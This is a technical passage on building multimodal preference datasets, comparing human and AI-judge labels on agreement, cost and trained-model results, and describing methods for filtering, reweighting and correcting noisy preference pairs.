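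That doesn't help when the judge and the answering model misread the image in the same way. In one photograph, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook pieces of wood for beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most other judges gave this caption less than their usual score, but Gemini gave it a perfect 1.0, compared with an average of 0.76 for its own captions. Swapping the order or matching the lengths would not have caught the error. Asking Gemini to check the caption claim by claim would not have caught it either if Gemini still saw beehives. A judge from another model family might catch it, unless both families learned the same mistake from shared training data.

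## Human and AI labels compared on agreement, cost and trained models

The faults of AI judges would matter less if human annotators made as many mistakes. People overlook errors, favour longer answers and contradict their own earlier choices. To choose between human annotators and AI judges, a developer needs to know how often each picks the better answer, what their labels cost, and whether models trained on those labels differ.

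### Similar agreement, opposite conclusions

For VLFeedback, Li and colleagues had volunteers compare the answers in 200 random pairs, using the same guidelines as GPT-4V. Two people preferred the same answer 76% of the time, as did a person and GPT-4V. On 200 pairs from red-teaming prompts, people agreed with each other 69% of the time and with GPT-4V 71% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true rate of agreement between GPT-4V and people may be somewhat higher or lower than the rate between people.

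Even if the agreement rates are equal, people and GPT-4V may make different kinds of errors. By the calculation used for LLaVA-RLHF's annotators, 76% agreement means that people are right 86% of the time. GPT-4V must then also be right 86% of the time, provided its mistakes are independent of theirs. Either would produce about 14,000 wrong labels in 100,000 pairs. If people's mistakes are slips of attention, they favour no particular kind of answer and partly cancel out. If GPT-4V's mistakes mostly favour long answers with an invented detail, the policy gets thousands of examples that reward inventing details. Li and colleagues list a preference for wordy but inaccurate answers among the possible biases of their dataset.

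Extra votes help correct random mistakes, but not mistakes that a labeler repeats. A majority of three such people would be right about 95% of the time, while GPT-4V would tend to misread the same picture on every attempt. People and GPT-4V may also share a bias, such as favoring longer answers. They would then agree on some pairs where both are wrong, and both would be less accurate than 86%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that models can't yet replace human annotators. Their evidence is that GPT-4o chose the same answer as MM-RLHF's annotators in 74% of 170 pairs, and ordered every pair correctly for only half of the questions. But 74% is almost the same as GPT-4V's 76% agreement on VLFeedback, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that a model can replace people.

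Li and colleagues compared how well GPT-4V and a second person each agreed with the first person's labels. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the labels in their own dataset, which their annotators match by definition. Those labels are probably better than one volunteer's, because experts had checked the annotators' work. But to show that people label better than GPT-4o, a second group would have to label the same pairs without seeing the first group's choices.

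GPT-4o was right on 95% of the pairs from long questions and 56% of those from short ones, though each figure comes from fewer than 40 pairs. These results also don't fit the idea that models mainly miss small differences between long answers.

*DT2IT-MRM* lists GPT-4o at only 58.2% on the same test, with every pair right for 26% of the questions. Its score on video pairs is 40% instead of 80%. Both teams used the same pairs, so sampling error can't explain the gap. They may have used different judging prompts, versions of GPT-4o or ways of showing it the videos. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on the whole set-up, and a developer who copies only the choice of model may get a much less accurate judge.

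Newer judges also disagree with people when they mark single answers. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle several media, had people and a Gemini judge mark outputs as correct or incorrect, and they agreed on 70.8% of the judgements. Both marked between 50% and 60% of the outputs correct, so chance would give about 50% agreement. Corrected for chance, the agreement is 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers examined a small sample of the disagreements and found that the judge was plainly wrong in some but not all of them.

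Two AI judges can agree almost completely when they have a reference answer. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of scientific questions, GPT-5.5 regraded 1,111 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had already graded, and reached the same verdict on all but one. Gemini was stricter in the disputed case, even though the answers were its own. The comparison included no human judges, but it suggests that the choice of judge matters little when the task is to match an answer to a known one. Open-ended descriptions usually have no reference answer.

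### How accurate current judges are

Reward benchmarks have more recent results because researchers keep testing new judges on them. In February 2025, *Multimodal RewardBench* tested judges on 5,211 pairs with expert labels. The best two, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right 72% of the time. On the 4,711 public pairs, *DT2IT-MRM* reports 75.3% accuracy for GPT-5.2 and 79.3% for its own reward model.

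*MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on the same benchmark. It averages scores across four groups of questions instead of counting every pair equally, which raises GPT-4o's score from 70.8% to 74.9%. This averaging therefore accounts for a few points, but Gemini 3 Pro is still far ahead of GPT-4o.

VL-RewardBench, with 1,247 pairs, shows where judges have improved. The first three rows are general-purpose models that researchers prompted to judge, and the last two are models trained for judging. The average gives each part equal weight:

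| Judge | General requests | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.5% | 71.8% | 76.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.6% | 78.9% | 86.7% | 73.4% |
| MSRL, 8 billion parameters | 75.4% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
| DT2IT-MRM, 8 billion parameters | 63.0% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro beats GPT-4o by 16 points on reasoning but by less than 6 on general requests, where it is barely better than guessing. The split is similar on Multimodal RewardBench, where GPT-5.2 is about 11 points better than GPT-4o on mathematics but about 11 points worse on pairs that test general preference. General-purpose judges have improved most where there is a fact or a calculation to check, and little on matters of taste. But the human labels on matters of taste are probably noisier too, which limits how well any judge can score.

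DT2IT-MRM's score rises to 83.5% when every pair counts equally, because about 60% of the pairs concern hallucination, where it scores highest. Its developers removed training samples that overlapped with the benchmarks, but specialised models are still trained on pairs much like those in the tests, while general-purpose judges may not have been.

Some published scores are wrong by a wide margin. Wang, Huo and colleagues list an earlier judge, R1-Reward, at 71.4% on VL-RewardBench, a figure they took from its developers. *DT2IT-MRM* reports 46.6% instead. According to that paper, the original evaluation always showed the better answer first, so a judge that favours the first answer would have scored well whatever the answers said. The paper also reports that R1-Reward often repeated itself until no verdict could be extracted.

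*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), which has harder prompts and includes generated images, reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 66% and 75%, GPT-4o scored 59%, and people scored over 90%. The benchmark includes only pairs on which experts strongly agreed, so people's score is high partly because of this selection and isn't comparable with the 76% from VLFeedback. Still, the models misjudged many pairs that people found clear. On the generated-image part, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4% and GPT-5 scored 70.5%.

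No single benchmark gives a stable ranking of AI judges. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports average scores across six multimodal reward benchmarks of 69.5% for GPT-5 and 67.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the six require the judge to pick the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25% on those. Stronger models than these have come out during 2026, so the scores probably understate how well the best judges available today perform.

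### What a label costs

Li and colleagues estimate that GPT-4V costs $0.0003 per score. Each prompt has four answers with three scores each, so its 12 scores cost $0.0036, which they round to $0.004. At the rounded price, all 82,385 prompts would cost about $330.

The paper's figures for the cost of human labels conflict. A table lists LLaVA-RLHF at $0.50 per sample, but the text puts the cost of GPT-4V's labels at about 1/45 of the human cost, which implies $0.18 per human-labeled sample. Sun and colleagues also give $0.50 when they include trials, but their main text gives $0.30.

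| Human price | Cost of one comparison | Multiple of $0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by VLFeedback's text | $0.18 | 45 |
| LLaVA-RLHF's main text | $0.30 | 75 |
| VLFeedback's table | $0.50 | 125 |

These ratios understate the difference, because a human comparison gives one pair and a VLFeedback prompt gives almost five on average. GPT-4V's labels cost about $0.0008 per pair, while a human comparison costs $0.30, roughly 360 times as much.

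None of these prices covers sampling the answers or writing and testing the guidelines. The $330 also excludes the time of the volunteers who checked GPT-4V against 400 pairs. More careful judging costs more. For *DT2IT-MRM*, GPT-5.2 scored all the answers to a prompt together and then scored each one again separately, and the researchers kept only pairs that came out in the same order both times. With four answers, that takes five requests instead of one. *You Only Judge Once* instead uses a reward model that scores all the answers in a single pass. With $N$ answers, this is up to $N$ times as fast as scoring them one by one, and it was also more accurate.

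Human labels have larger hidden costs. For *LPOI*, three workers judged each pair at up to 50 cents per task, so a pair cost up to $1.50 if a task was one comparison. MM-RLHF's annotators spent eight minutes on each long question. At PlaylistEval's average pay of $8.23 an hour, that would cost about $1.10 per question, or $10,500 for all 9,575. AI labels for the same questions would cost $38 at VLFeedback's price. The $10,500 excludes the cost of the eight experts, relabelling and the other 20,000 prompts.

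### Models trained on each kind of label

Li and colleagues also compared the two kinds of data by training a copy of Qwen-VL-Chat on each. They trained one on RLHF-V's 1,400 human corrections. For the other, they drew 1,400 random prompts from VLFeedback and paired GPT-4V's highest- and lowest-ranked answers for each.

The copy trained on VLFeedback improved on MME's perception questions and on MM-Vet, and stayed about level on MME's cognition questions and on the hallucination test MMHal-Bench. The copy trained on RLHF-V improved on MMHal-Bench but got worse on MME cognition and MM-Vet. Li and colleagues conclude that AI labels improve models more broadly than human ones. The two datasets, however, differ in much more than who labelled them:

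| | RLHF-V | VLFeedback sample |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | General instructions and image descriptions | Ten sources, including documents, medicine and safety |
| Answers | One model's answers and human corrections of them | Answers from a pool of 12 models |
| Difference within a pair | A few corrected passages | The best and worst of at least four answers |
| Labels | People | GPT-4V |

The source of the answers could matter a great deal. If four of the 12 models answered each prompt, GPT-4V answered about a third of the prompts. Its answers had by far the highest average score, so many of the chosen answers were probably its own. The policy could then learn from a stronger model's text, regardless of who labelled the pairs. Some of the other answers came from Qwen-VL-Chat, the model being trained, so part of this data was on-policy, whereas none of RLHF-V's data was.

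Another result makes it harder to credit GPT-4V's labels. Training on a fifth of VLFeedback did not improve the MM-Vet score, but training on 1,400 pairs of best and worst answers did. The wide gap in quality between the paired answers may explain the improvement, or the improvement may be noise.

The losses from RLHF-V may come from its narrow aim. Li and colleagues ran the same tests on released models, including two trained to reduce hallucination: LLaVA-RLHF, which uses human labels, and POVID, which uses errors that GPT-4V inserted. The MMHal-Bench score rose from 1.76 to 2.05 with LLaVA-RLHF and from 2.42 to 2.69 with POVID. MME perception fell by 112 points with LLaVA-RLHF and by 87 with POVID, and both models also got worse on MMMU. Training on a dataset about one fault seems to make a model lose some general ability, whether the labels come from humans or AI.

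*VaPR* (2025) also compares released models, one trained on human labels (LLaVA-RLHF) and several trained on AI feedback. Each model has its own prompts, answers and training method, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels either.

Reward models allow a comparison at equal size. For *DT2IT-MRM*, the researchers trained one on 50,000 pairs from MM-RLHF and another on 50,000 of their own, which GPT-5.2 had labelled with the help of reference answers. They did the same with VLFeedback at 317,000 pairs. The last column is the test drawn from MM-RLHF:

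| Training pairs | Labels | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF, 50,000 | People | 51.2% | 75.7% | 94.7% |
| DT2IT-MRM, 50,000 | GPT-5.2 | 75.9% | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| VLFeedback, 317,000 | GPT-4V | 63.4% | 74.9% | 81.8% |
| DT2IT-MRM, 317,000 | GPT-5.2 | 77.9% | 79.1% | 80.6% |

The human-labelled set, MM-RLHF, produced the best score on its own annotators' choices but scored close to chance on VL-RewardBench. *DT2IT-MRM* suggests that style may be to blame, because MM-RLHF compares answers from a fixed group of models, while in the DT2IT-MRM data one model usually writes all the answers to a prompt. The two AI-labelled sets of 317,000 pairs also differ by more than 14 points on VL-RewardBench, so how a team builds its pairs can change the result substantially even without human labels.

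### An experiment that would isolate the labeller

In all these comparisons, the prompts or the answers change along with the labeller. In a controlled experiment, people and an AI judge would separately label the same answer pairs for the same prompts. Developers would then train copies of one model on each set of labels, using the same settings and several random seeds. Evaluators who had labelled none of the pairs would compare the resulting models.

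If people and the judge agree on 76% of the pairs, the two training sets differ in only 24% of their labels. With 1,400 pairs, that is 336 labels, and their effect could easily be lost in the noise of training. With 20,000 pairs, 4,800 labels would differ, and the human labels would cost $6,000 at 30 cents each. Developers could also train two more copies of the model on the disputed pairs alone, one with the human labels and one with the judge's. Those labels would be exact opposites, so any systematic difference between people and the judge should show up clearly.

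### The case for people and the case for judges

A preference dataset is usually meant to record what people want, which an AI judge can only predict. People may also notice when a question has no answer, as MM-RLHF's annotators did with an unsolvable geometry problem. Extra votes can remove many of the mistakes human annotators make. The survey *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes human rankings as closer to human intent and machine rankings as limited by the biases of the model that produces them.

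The main argument for AI judges is that they can supply many more labels for the same money. Suppose people are right 86% of the time and a judge is right 75% of the time. Right labels then exceed wrong ones by 72 percentage points for people and 50 for the judge. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs about $(72/50)^2 = 2.1$ times as many judge labels to get an equally clear signal. At one hundredth of the price per label, these cost about 2% as much as the human labels. The developer can therefore afford to cover documents, charts and medical images as well as photographs, and to label fresh answers each time the policy changes. Human labels for the old answers become less useful as the policy moves away from them.

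This calculation works only if the judge's mistakes are random. If they all favour the same kind of answer, extra labels strengthen that bias in the policy. So whether the judge's errors follow a pattern the policy can learn matters more to the choice than the judge's average accuracy.

### Dividing the work between people and models

Zhang and colleagues propose having their reward model share the labelling with human annotators in future, to lower the cost. One way to divide the work is to have an AI judge label the easy pairs and send the hard ones to people. A pair can be treated as hard if the judge's verdict changes when the order of the two answers is swapped.

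Suppose a judge gives the same verdict both times on 80% of pairs and is right on 90% of those. On the other 20% it is no better than chance. People are right on 89% of the easy pairs and 75% of the hard ones. These are the results for 1,000 pairs, at 30 cents per human label:

| Who labels | Right labels | Cost of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 82% | None |
| People alone | 86% | $300 |
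| The judge, with hard pairs sent to people | 87% | $60 |

In this example, splitting the work between people and the judge is as accurate as human labelling at a fifth of the cost. But the judge confidently mislabels 80 pairs that no person sees. A judge that mistakes wood for beehives will do so whichever answer comes first. These mistakes are also the most likely to form a pattern, so people need to check some of the confident labels too.

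Having people check a random 400 of them would cost $120 and estimate how often people disagree with the judge to within about 4 percentage points. It is harder to tell who is right, because with the numbers above, one person would disagree with the judge on about 19% of the easy pairs and be wrong in slightly more than half of those disagreements. Spot checks therefore need experts or several people per pair. They work best when done separately for each topic, since a judge that is accurate on photographs may fail on maps.

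Models can check people's labels too. *DT2IT-MRM* used reward models and a panel of multimodal models to correct or remove doubtful labels in five public datasets, two of which (MM-RLHF and WildVision's votes) have human labels. Training on the corrected data raised a reward model's score across three benchmarks from 75.5% to 80.5%, but lowered its score on MM-RLHF's own test from 92.9% to 89.4%. The labels that the models overruled may have included both errors and real preferences of MM-RLHF's annotators that the models didn't share, and we can't distinguish the two from a higher average on other benchmarks.

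### Learning to judge from text

Labelled text pairs are much easier to find than labelled pairs about images. Wang, Huo and colleagues used this in MSRL, published in March 2026, which teaches a model to compare text answers before it compares answers about pictures. They started with InternVL3.5, a multimodal model, and trained it in three stages:

1. The model studied 40,000 text comparisons with written reasons. It then judged 400,000 more by reinforcement learning, earning a reward whenever it picked the labelled answer. The part of the model that processes images stayed frozen.
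2. It judged 20,000 multimodal pairs in which a GPT-5 caption replaced each image or video. The researchers then trained it to give the same reasoning when it saw the image.
3. It judged another 20,000 multimodal pairs with the images and videos in place.

In the second stage, the researchers had the model write several explanations for each pair and discarded those whose verdict differed from the majority. From the rest, they kept the one with the highest confidence as the example for the model to imitate. The model also learned to write its own caption before judging, so that its reasoning could refer to a description.

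The 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.6% for one trained only on the multimodal pairs. On Multimodal RewardBench, the scores were 80.5% and 76.2%. Most of the gain came from the text, since the VL-RewardBench score fell to 68.8% without the first stage but only to 72.6% without the last. The captioned pairs in the second stage came from multimodal datasets and kept their labels, so the 72.6% doesn't show that multimodal labels are unnecessary.

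Text training raised the score on general requests by 18 points, from 57.2% to 75.4%, but raised the score on hallucination by less than 4. This difference is consistent with text teaching a model to compare two answers but not to interpret an image. It is also a reason for some caution about the overall gain, since judges can score well on VL-RewardBench without seeing the images. Testing MSRL's model without the images would show how much of its improvement depends on them.

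For a developer with a limited budget, MSRL suggests using text comparisons to teach general habits of judging and reserving human effort for pairs that depend on a visual detail, where text can't help. In its tests, even 5,000 multimodal pairs in the last stage brought a substantial improvement.

### What developers report doing

In 2024, Llama 3's developers reported using human labels, and MiniCPM-V's developers reported using AI labels. *Jais 2* (2026), a text-only family of Arabic models, is a more recent example of AI labelling. Its developers assembled over 200,000 preference pairs for DPO, covering conversation, Arabic, mathematics and following instructions. To expand the set, they had their model answer newly generated instructions, then had a leading language model criticise each answer and supply a preferred one. Because the AI judge also supplies the text that the policy should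 imitate, its style and mistakes can enter the dataset through the chosen answers as well as the labels.

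## Finding and removing bad pairs

Whoever labels the answers, some of the finished pairs will teach a model nothing or teach it something wrong. They can have several kinds of fault, and each needs its own test. For a photograph of two cats on a sofa, a pair may mark "three cats" as the better answer, or compare two equivalent answers, such as "two cats" and "a pair of cats". It may compare "two cats" with "a bowl of soup", which the model would never have written. The chosen answer may be the longer one, as it is in most other pairs. The rejected answer may also contradict itself, so that it can be recognized as wrong without the photograph.

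### Wrong labels and near-ties

Spot checks by experts can show roughly how many labels are wrong, but finding the rest of the wrong labels takes an automatic filter.

A builder can test the filter by adding known errors. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a text-only study of noisy labels, randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of pairs. Doing the same to a multimodal dataset lets the builder count how many swapped pairs the filter catches and how many good pairs it removes. The filter will probably do better on this test than on real errors, because random swaps affect easy pairs as often as hard ones, while annotators mostly make mistakes on hard ones.

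The usual way to find near-ties is to score both answers and look for small gaps. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) describes a filter for image generators that dropped pairs in which a picture and its damaged copy got nearly the same score from a model. This cut 10,475 candidates to 4,041. A small gap doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are bad. *OSPO* (2025), also about image generation, checks this with questions about each picture. It drops a pair if the preferred picture scores below 0.6 overall or if the rejected one passes every question. The same two rules would work for text answers that a judge checks claim by claim.

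It is less clear that near-ties do harm. In a simulation, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) varied the share of pairs with nearly random labels from 10% to 80%, and the reward model's choices got worse as the share rose. The paper presents this as support for filtering, but the total number of pairs stayed the same, so each near-tie replaced a clearer pair. The simulation therefore shows that near-ties are less useful than clear pairs, but it doesn't show that deleting them helps.

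### Pairs that are too easy

To find out whether easy pairs teach anything, a builder can rank the pairs by difficulty and train on each part separately. Qiu and colleagues did this with DA-DPO's training pairs. They ranked the pairs in two ways: by how much better the chosen answer matched the image according to CLIP, and by how much more probable LLaVA 1.5-7B found it. They then trained a copy of LLaVA 1.5-7B with ordinary DPO on each quarter. The table gives the share of its descriptions that mention an absent object, which was 54.7% before training:

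| Quarter of the pairs | Ranked by CLIP | Ranked by LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 41.3% | 46.7% |
| Second hardest | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Second easiest | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| Easiest | 52.7% | 46.3% |

Training on the quarter of pairs that CLIP ranked easiest barely improved the model, but training on the quarter that LLaVA ranked easiest worked as well as training on its hardest quarter. This may be partly because LLaVA's measure adds up the log-probabilities of all the words, so a pair with a much longer rejected answer counts as easy regardless of what the answer says. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the hardest quarter also contains wrong labels, such as "rejected" answers that are correct. A builder who wants to delete easy pairs should therefore test the ranking in a small training run first.

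### Length and other cues in the text

It takes seconds to count how often the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that it was longer in 31.5% of POVID's pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. In a dataset balanced for length, the figure would be near 50%.

Some imbalances come from how a builder prompts the model. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) describes pairs where the model gets a hint about the image for only one answer, which can make the answers differ in length. Giving hints for both answers, some right and some wrong, kept their lengths similar.

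Balancing length removes only one cue. When Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the lengths in their test sets, reward models that had never been given an image still picked the chosen answer far more often than chance. In POVID, for example, inserted errors often add details unrelated to the question, and a model can learn to reject answers that contain them. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) cites this kind of cue as the reason its developers didn't build pairs by inserting errors.

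### Labels that a model can guess without the image

To measure all such cues at once, a builder can delete the images, train a reward model on the remaining text, and test it on pairs held out from training. Li, Wen and colleagues did this with InternVL2-8B. Guessing would score 50%:

| Training | Test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
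| Text only | Text only | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| With images | Text only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) has a formula for how much accuracy survives without the image, after subtracting the accuracy $c$ of guessing:

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

For VLFeedback, this ratio is $(85.4 - 50)/(87.1 - 50) = 0.95$, so the image accounts for only about 5% of what the reward model learned beyond guessing. Subtracting $c$ matters most when scores are low. Two visual benchmarks in that paper have similar ratios without the subtraction (0.83 and 0.85) but very different ones with it (0.27 and 0.66).

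A high text-only score doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, since a rambling answer is worse with or without the picture. Testing on another dataset helps to separate answer quality from cues specific to one dataset. The reward models trained with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on their own datasets but 68.1% on the other two. On pairs from those other two, they were 39.5 points less accurate when the text-only model was wrong than when it was right, so they had relied heavily on the text even with the image available.

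In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran the same test with DPO. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model Bunny on 10,000 VLFeedback pairs, once with the images and once without, and the two versions scored about the same on MMHal-Bench. However, ordinary DPO with images had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little improvement to attribute to the images.

Deleting every pair where the text-only model agrees with the label can raise the share of wrong labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the text-only model picks the truly better answer 90% of the time. It agrees with 810 of the 900 right labels and 10 of the 100 wrong ones. Deleting those 820 pairs leaves 180, half of them with wrong labels.

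Li, Wen and colleagues keep every pair and change its weight instead. They train a text-only reward model alongside the ordinary one and multiply each pair's loss by

$$\frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{image}}}$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ and $L_{\text{image}}$ are the two models' losses on that pair. If the text gives the label away, the losses might be 0.1 and 0.3, for a weight of 0.25. If the image is needed, they might be 2.0 and 0.5, for a weight of 0.8. A wrong label that surprises both models equally gets 0.5, so this method also gives wrong labels more weight than easy pairs, but far less extremely than deletion does.

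The weights raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar ones only from 91.4% to 90.2%. They also helped choose the best of 64 answers. With an ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V, the chosen answers scored 39.9 on MM-Vet, worse than the 43.4 without selection. With the weighted model, they scored 44.5.

### Keeping pairs on which three judges agree

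Filtering by agreement takes less diagnosis, because the builder just asks several judges and keeps the pairs they agree on. *Learning What Matters*, from April 2026, filters about 414,200 pairs from seven datasets this way. Three of the datasets (VLFeedback, RLAIF-V and SPA-VL) have AI labels. People made or checked most of the labels in the other four, which are VisionArena, WildVision, RLHF-V and MM-RLHF.

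The judges are Qwen3-VL-235B, GLM-4.5V and InternVL3-78B. Each starts with a list of 21 skills, such as counting objects or reading diagrams, and picks the three that matter most for the question. Once the judges agree on the skills, each compares the two answers on them and gives an overall verdict. A pair stays only if all three judges prefer the answer that the original label marks as chosen. This leaves about 321,300 pairs, or 77.6%.

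The 92,900 lost pairs include wrong labels, but also right labels that a judge got wrong. InternVL3-78B is right on only 58% of the difficult pairs in VL-RewardBench, according to the same paper. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 easy pairs with 10% wrong labels and 1,000 hard pairs with 25% wrong labels. Each judge picks the better answer 95% of the time on easy pairs and 60% on hard ones, and their mistakes are independent:

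| | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Share of wrong labels before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs | 772 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 10% | 0% |
| Hard pairs | 162 of 750 | 16 of 250 | 25% | 9% |

The labels are much cleaner, but hard pairs now make up 19% of the dataset instead of half. If the judges share a mistake, they keep wrong labels that match it and throw out correct ones that don't.

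Removing votes that judges disagree with does the most harm on questions of taste. If 60% of users prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, the votes record both views. Three judges that all prefer long answers would delete every vote for the short one, and the filtered data would then show unanimous support for the answer most users voted against. A builder can check for this by comparing the share of pairs that survive from each source, topic and type of question. If 90% of the captioning pairs survive but only 50% of the users' votes on creative writing do, someone should read a sample of the discarded votes.

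Human agreement can also serve as a filter, but few datasets have enough votes per pair. *UrbanAlign* (2026) uses comparisons of street photographs in which people chose the place that looked safer. Requiring at least two votes and a clear majority left 1,412 of 360,095 pairs, or 0.4%. Nearly all the rest had a single vote, so the filter mostly removed pairs for lack of votes rather than for disagreement.

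### How DT2IT-MRM rebuilds pairs and corrects labels

*DT2IT-MRM*, also from April 2026, both builds new pairs and repairs old ones. It criticises existing datasets on these grounds:

- **Style:** MM-RLHF compares the same few models throughout, so the style of the stronger ones can mark the chosen answer.
- **Strength:** The pairs used for IXC-2.5-Reward and for the model InternVL2.5-MPO are nearly all clear-cut, so a reward model sees few close comparisons and tends to overfit.
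- **Reliability:** The judges behind datasets such as VLFeedback had no reference answer. A judge that can't solve a problem can't reliably tell which solution is right, and the order of the answers may sway it.

The new pairs come from a five-step process:

1. The researchers collect prompts that already have reference answers.
2. They pick one of six models at random for each prompt and have it write all the answers, so that they share a style.
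3. GPT-5.2 compares the answers with the reference. It scores them from 0 to 10 on six criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and decides how much each criterion should count for that prompt.
4. If every answer scores low, a commercial model writes a better one with the reference in view. If every answer scores high, the original model answers again from a noisy copy of the image.
5. GPT-5.2 scores each answer again on its own. A pair stays only if both rounds of scoring put its answers in the same order.

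The fourth step can bring the style problem back, because the better answer then comes from a different source than the worse one. The researchers vary the commercial model to limit this.

They also reuse 133,000 human choices between two generated pictures. The reward model receives both pictures and the text prompt used to generate them, and must prefer the true sentence out of two, such as "Image 1 is better than Image 2". In a test with 50,000 pairs, this format scored 63.1% across three reward benchmarks, compared with 53.0% for Omni-Reward's format, which scores the text prompt against each picture separately.

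Finally, the researchers correct five public datasets: RLAIF-V, VLFeedback, POVID, WildVision's votes and MM-RLHF. A group of reward models estimates how much better each chosen answer is than the rejected one. The estimate is negative when the group scores the rejected answer higher. The researchers swap the labels of the most negative half of the pairs with negative estimates. Their own reward model then checks every pair. If its scores contradict a label, several multimodal models compare the two answers in both orders, and the majority result determines the label. The researchers drop only tied pairs. They then retrain the reward model on the corrected data, use it to recheck all the training data, and repeat the process once with further datasets.

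The table gives accuracy over all 6,128 pairs in the three benchmarks:

| Training data | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs, steps 1 to 3 | 355,000 | 76.1% |
| With step 4 | 405,000 | 76.9% |
| With step 5 | 337,000 | 78.7% |
| With choices between pictures | 470,000 | 79.4% |
| With the public datasets, uncorrected | 942,000 | 75.5% |
| With the public datasets, corrected | 929,000 | 80.5% |

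Step 5 removed 68,000 pairs, a sixth of the total, and still raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Correcting the public datasets shrank the mix by only 13,000 pairs, so the resulting 5-point gain came mainly from new labels rather than deletion.

Adding 459,000 corrected pairs from the public datasets raised accuracy by 1.1 points compared with leaving those datasets out. Accuracy rose on VL-RewardBench and on MM-RLHF's test but stayed at 79.3% on Multimodal RewardBench, which supplies most of the test pairs. The correction method is partly circular because a reward model helps choose the labels for its own next round of training. Any bias it has toward long answers will tend to carry over into the corrected labels.

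The new pairs also outperformed older datasets of the same size. At 83,000 pairs, they scored 78.5% against 73.2% for RLAIF-V, and at 337,000 pairs, they scored 78.7% against 65.9% for a later version of MMPR. RLAIF-V already takes both answers from one model, so matching their style can't explain its gap with the new pairs. The gap might come from the reference answers, the stronger judge or the choice of prompts.

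### Weighting pairs instead of deleting them

A filter either keeps a pair or drops it, so a small error in a score near the cut-off decides the outcome. Weighting avoids this. For MM-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues change DPO's $\beta$ for each pair according to its reward margin $\delta$, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's:

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_{\text{ori}}\big(1 + w(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

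They use $\beta_{\text{ori}} = 0.1$ and recommend $w = k = 0.5$. For a margin of 2, $\beta$ is $0.1 \times (1 + 0.5 \times 0.63) = 0.132$. They don't let $\beta$ fall below 0.1, and it stays below 0.15 however large the margin is. A pair that the reward model scores in the opposite order to its label therefore still trains the policy at the base strength.

DA-DPO multiplies $\beta$ by $1 + g$, where $g$ ranges from near 0 for the hardest pairs to near 1 for the easiest. $g$ is roughly the pair's rank on the CLIP and LLaVA measures, with more weight on the measure that matches the labels more often. With a base of 0.2, $\beta$ is about 0.2 for the hardest pairs and 0.4 for the easiest.

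Both methods thus raise $\beta$ for clear pairs, but for opposite reasons. Zhang and colleagues want to give clear pairs more influence because their labels are more reliable, while Qiu and colleagues want to give them less so that the policy learns from hard ones. Both effects occur, because a larger $\beta$ strengthens a pair's updates at first and weakens them once the policy has learned the pair. DPO's update for a pair has strength $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap $h(y_w) - h(y_l)$ that training has opened between the two answers. At the start $\Delta$ is 0, so a pair with $\beta = 0.4$ gets an update twice as strong as one with $\beta = 0.2$. Once $\Delta$ passes 4.4, the pair with the smaller $\beta$ gets the stronger update, and at 10 its update is about three times as strong.

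In DA-DPO's experiments, weighting worked better than deleting the easiest pairs. GQA and SEED-Bench test general understanding of images:

| Training of LLaVA 1.5-7B | Descriptions with an absent object | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 62.0% | 66.1% |
| DPO on all pairs | 43.3% | 45.3% | 57.7% |
| Easiest 10% deleted | 39.0% | 53.4% | 50.3% |
| Easiest 25% deleted | 38.3% | 53.3% | 51.1% |
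| Easiest 50% deleted | 42.7% | 56.3% | 52.2% |
| DA-DPO | 37.7% | 59.8% | 64.8% |

The paper's main results give DA-DPO's first figure as 39.7%, so it may have no lead on hallucination. Its advantage on the general tests is much larger. But its $\beta$ averages around 0.3, while ordinary DPO used 0.2, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Running ordinary DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.3 would show how much the weighting itself contributed.

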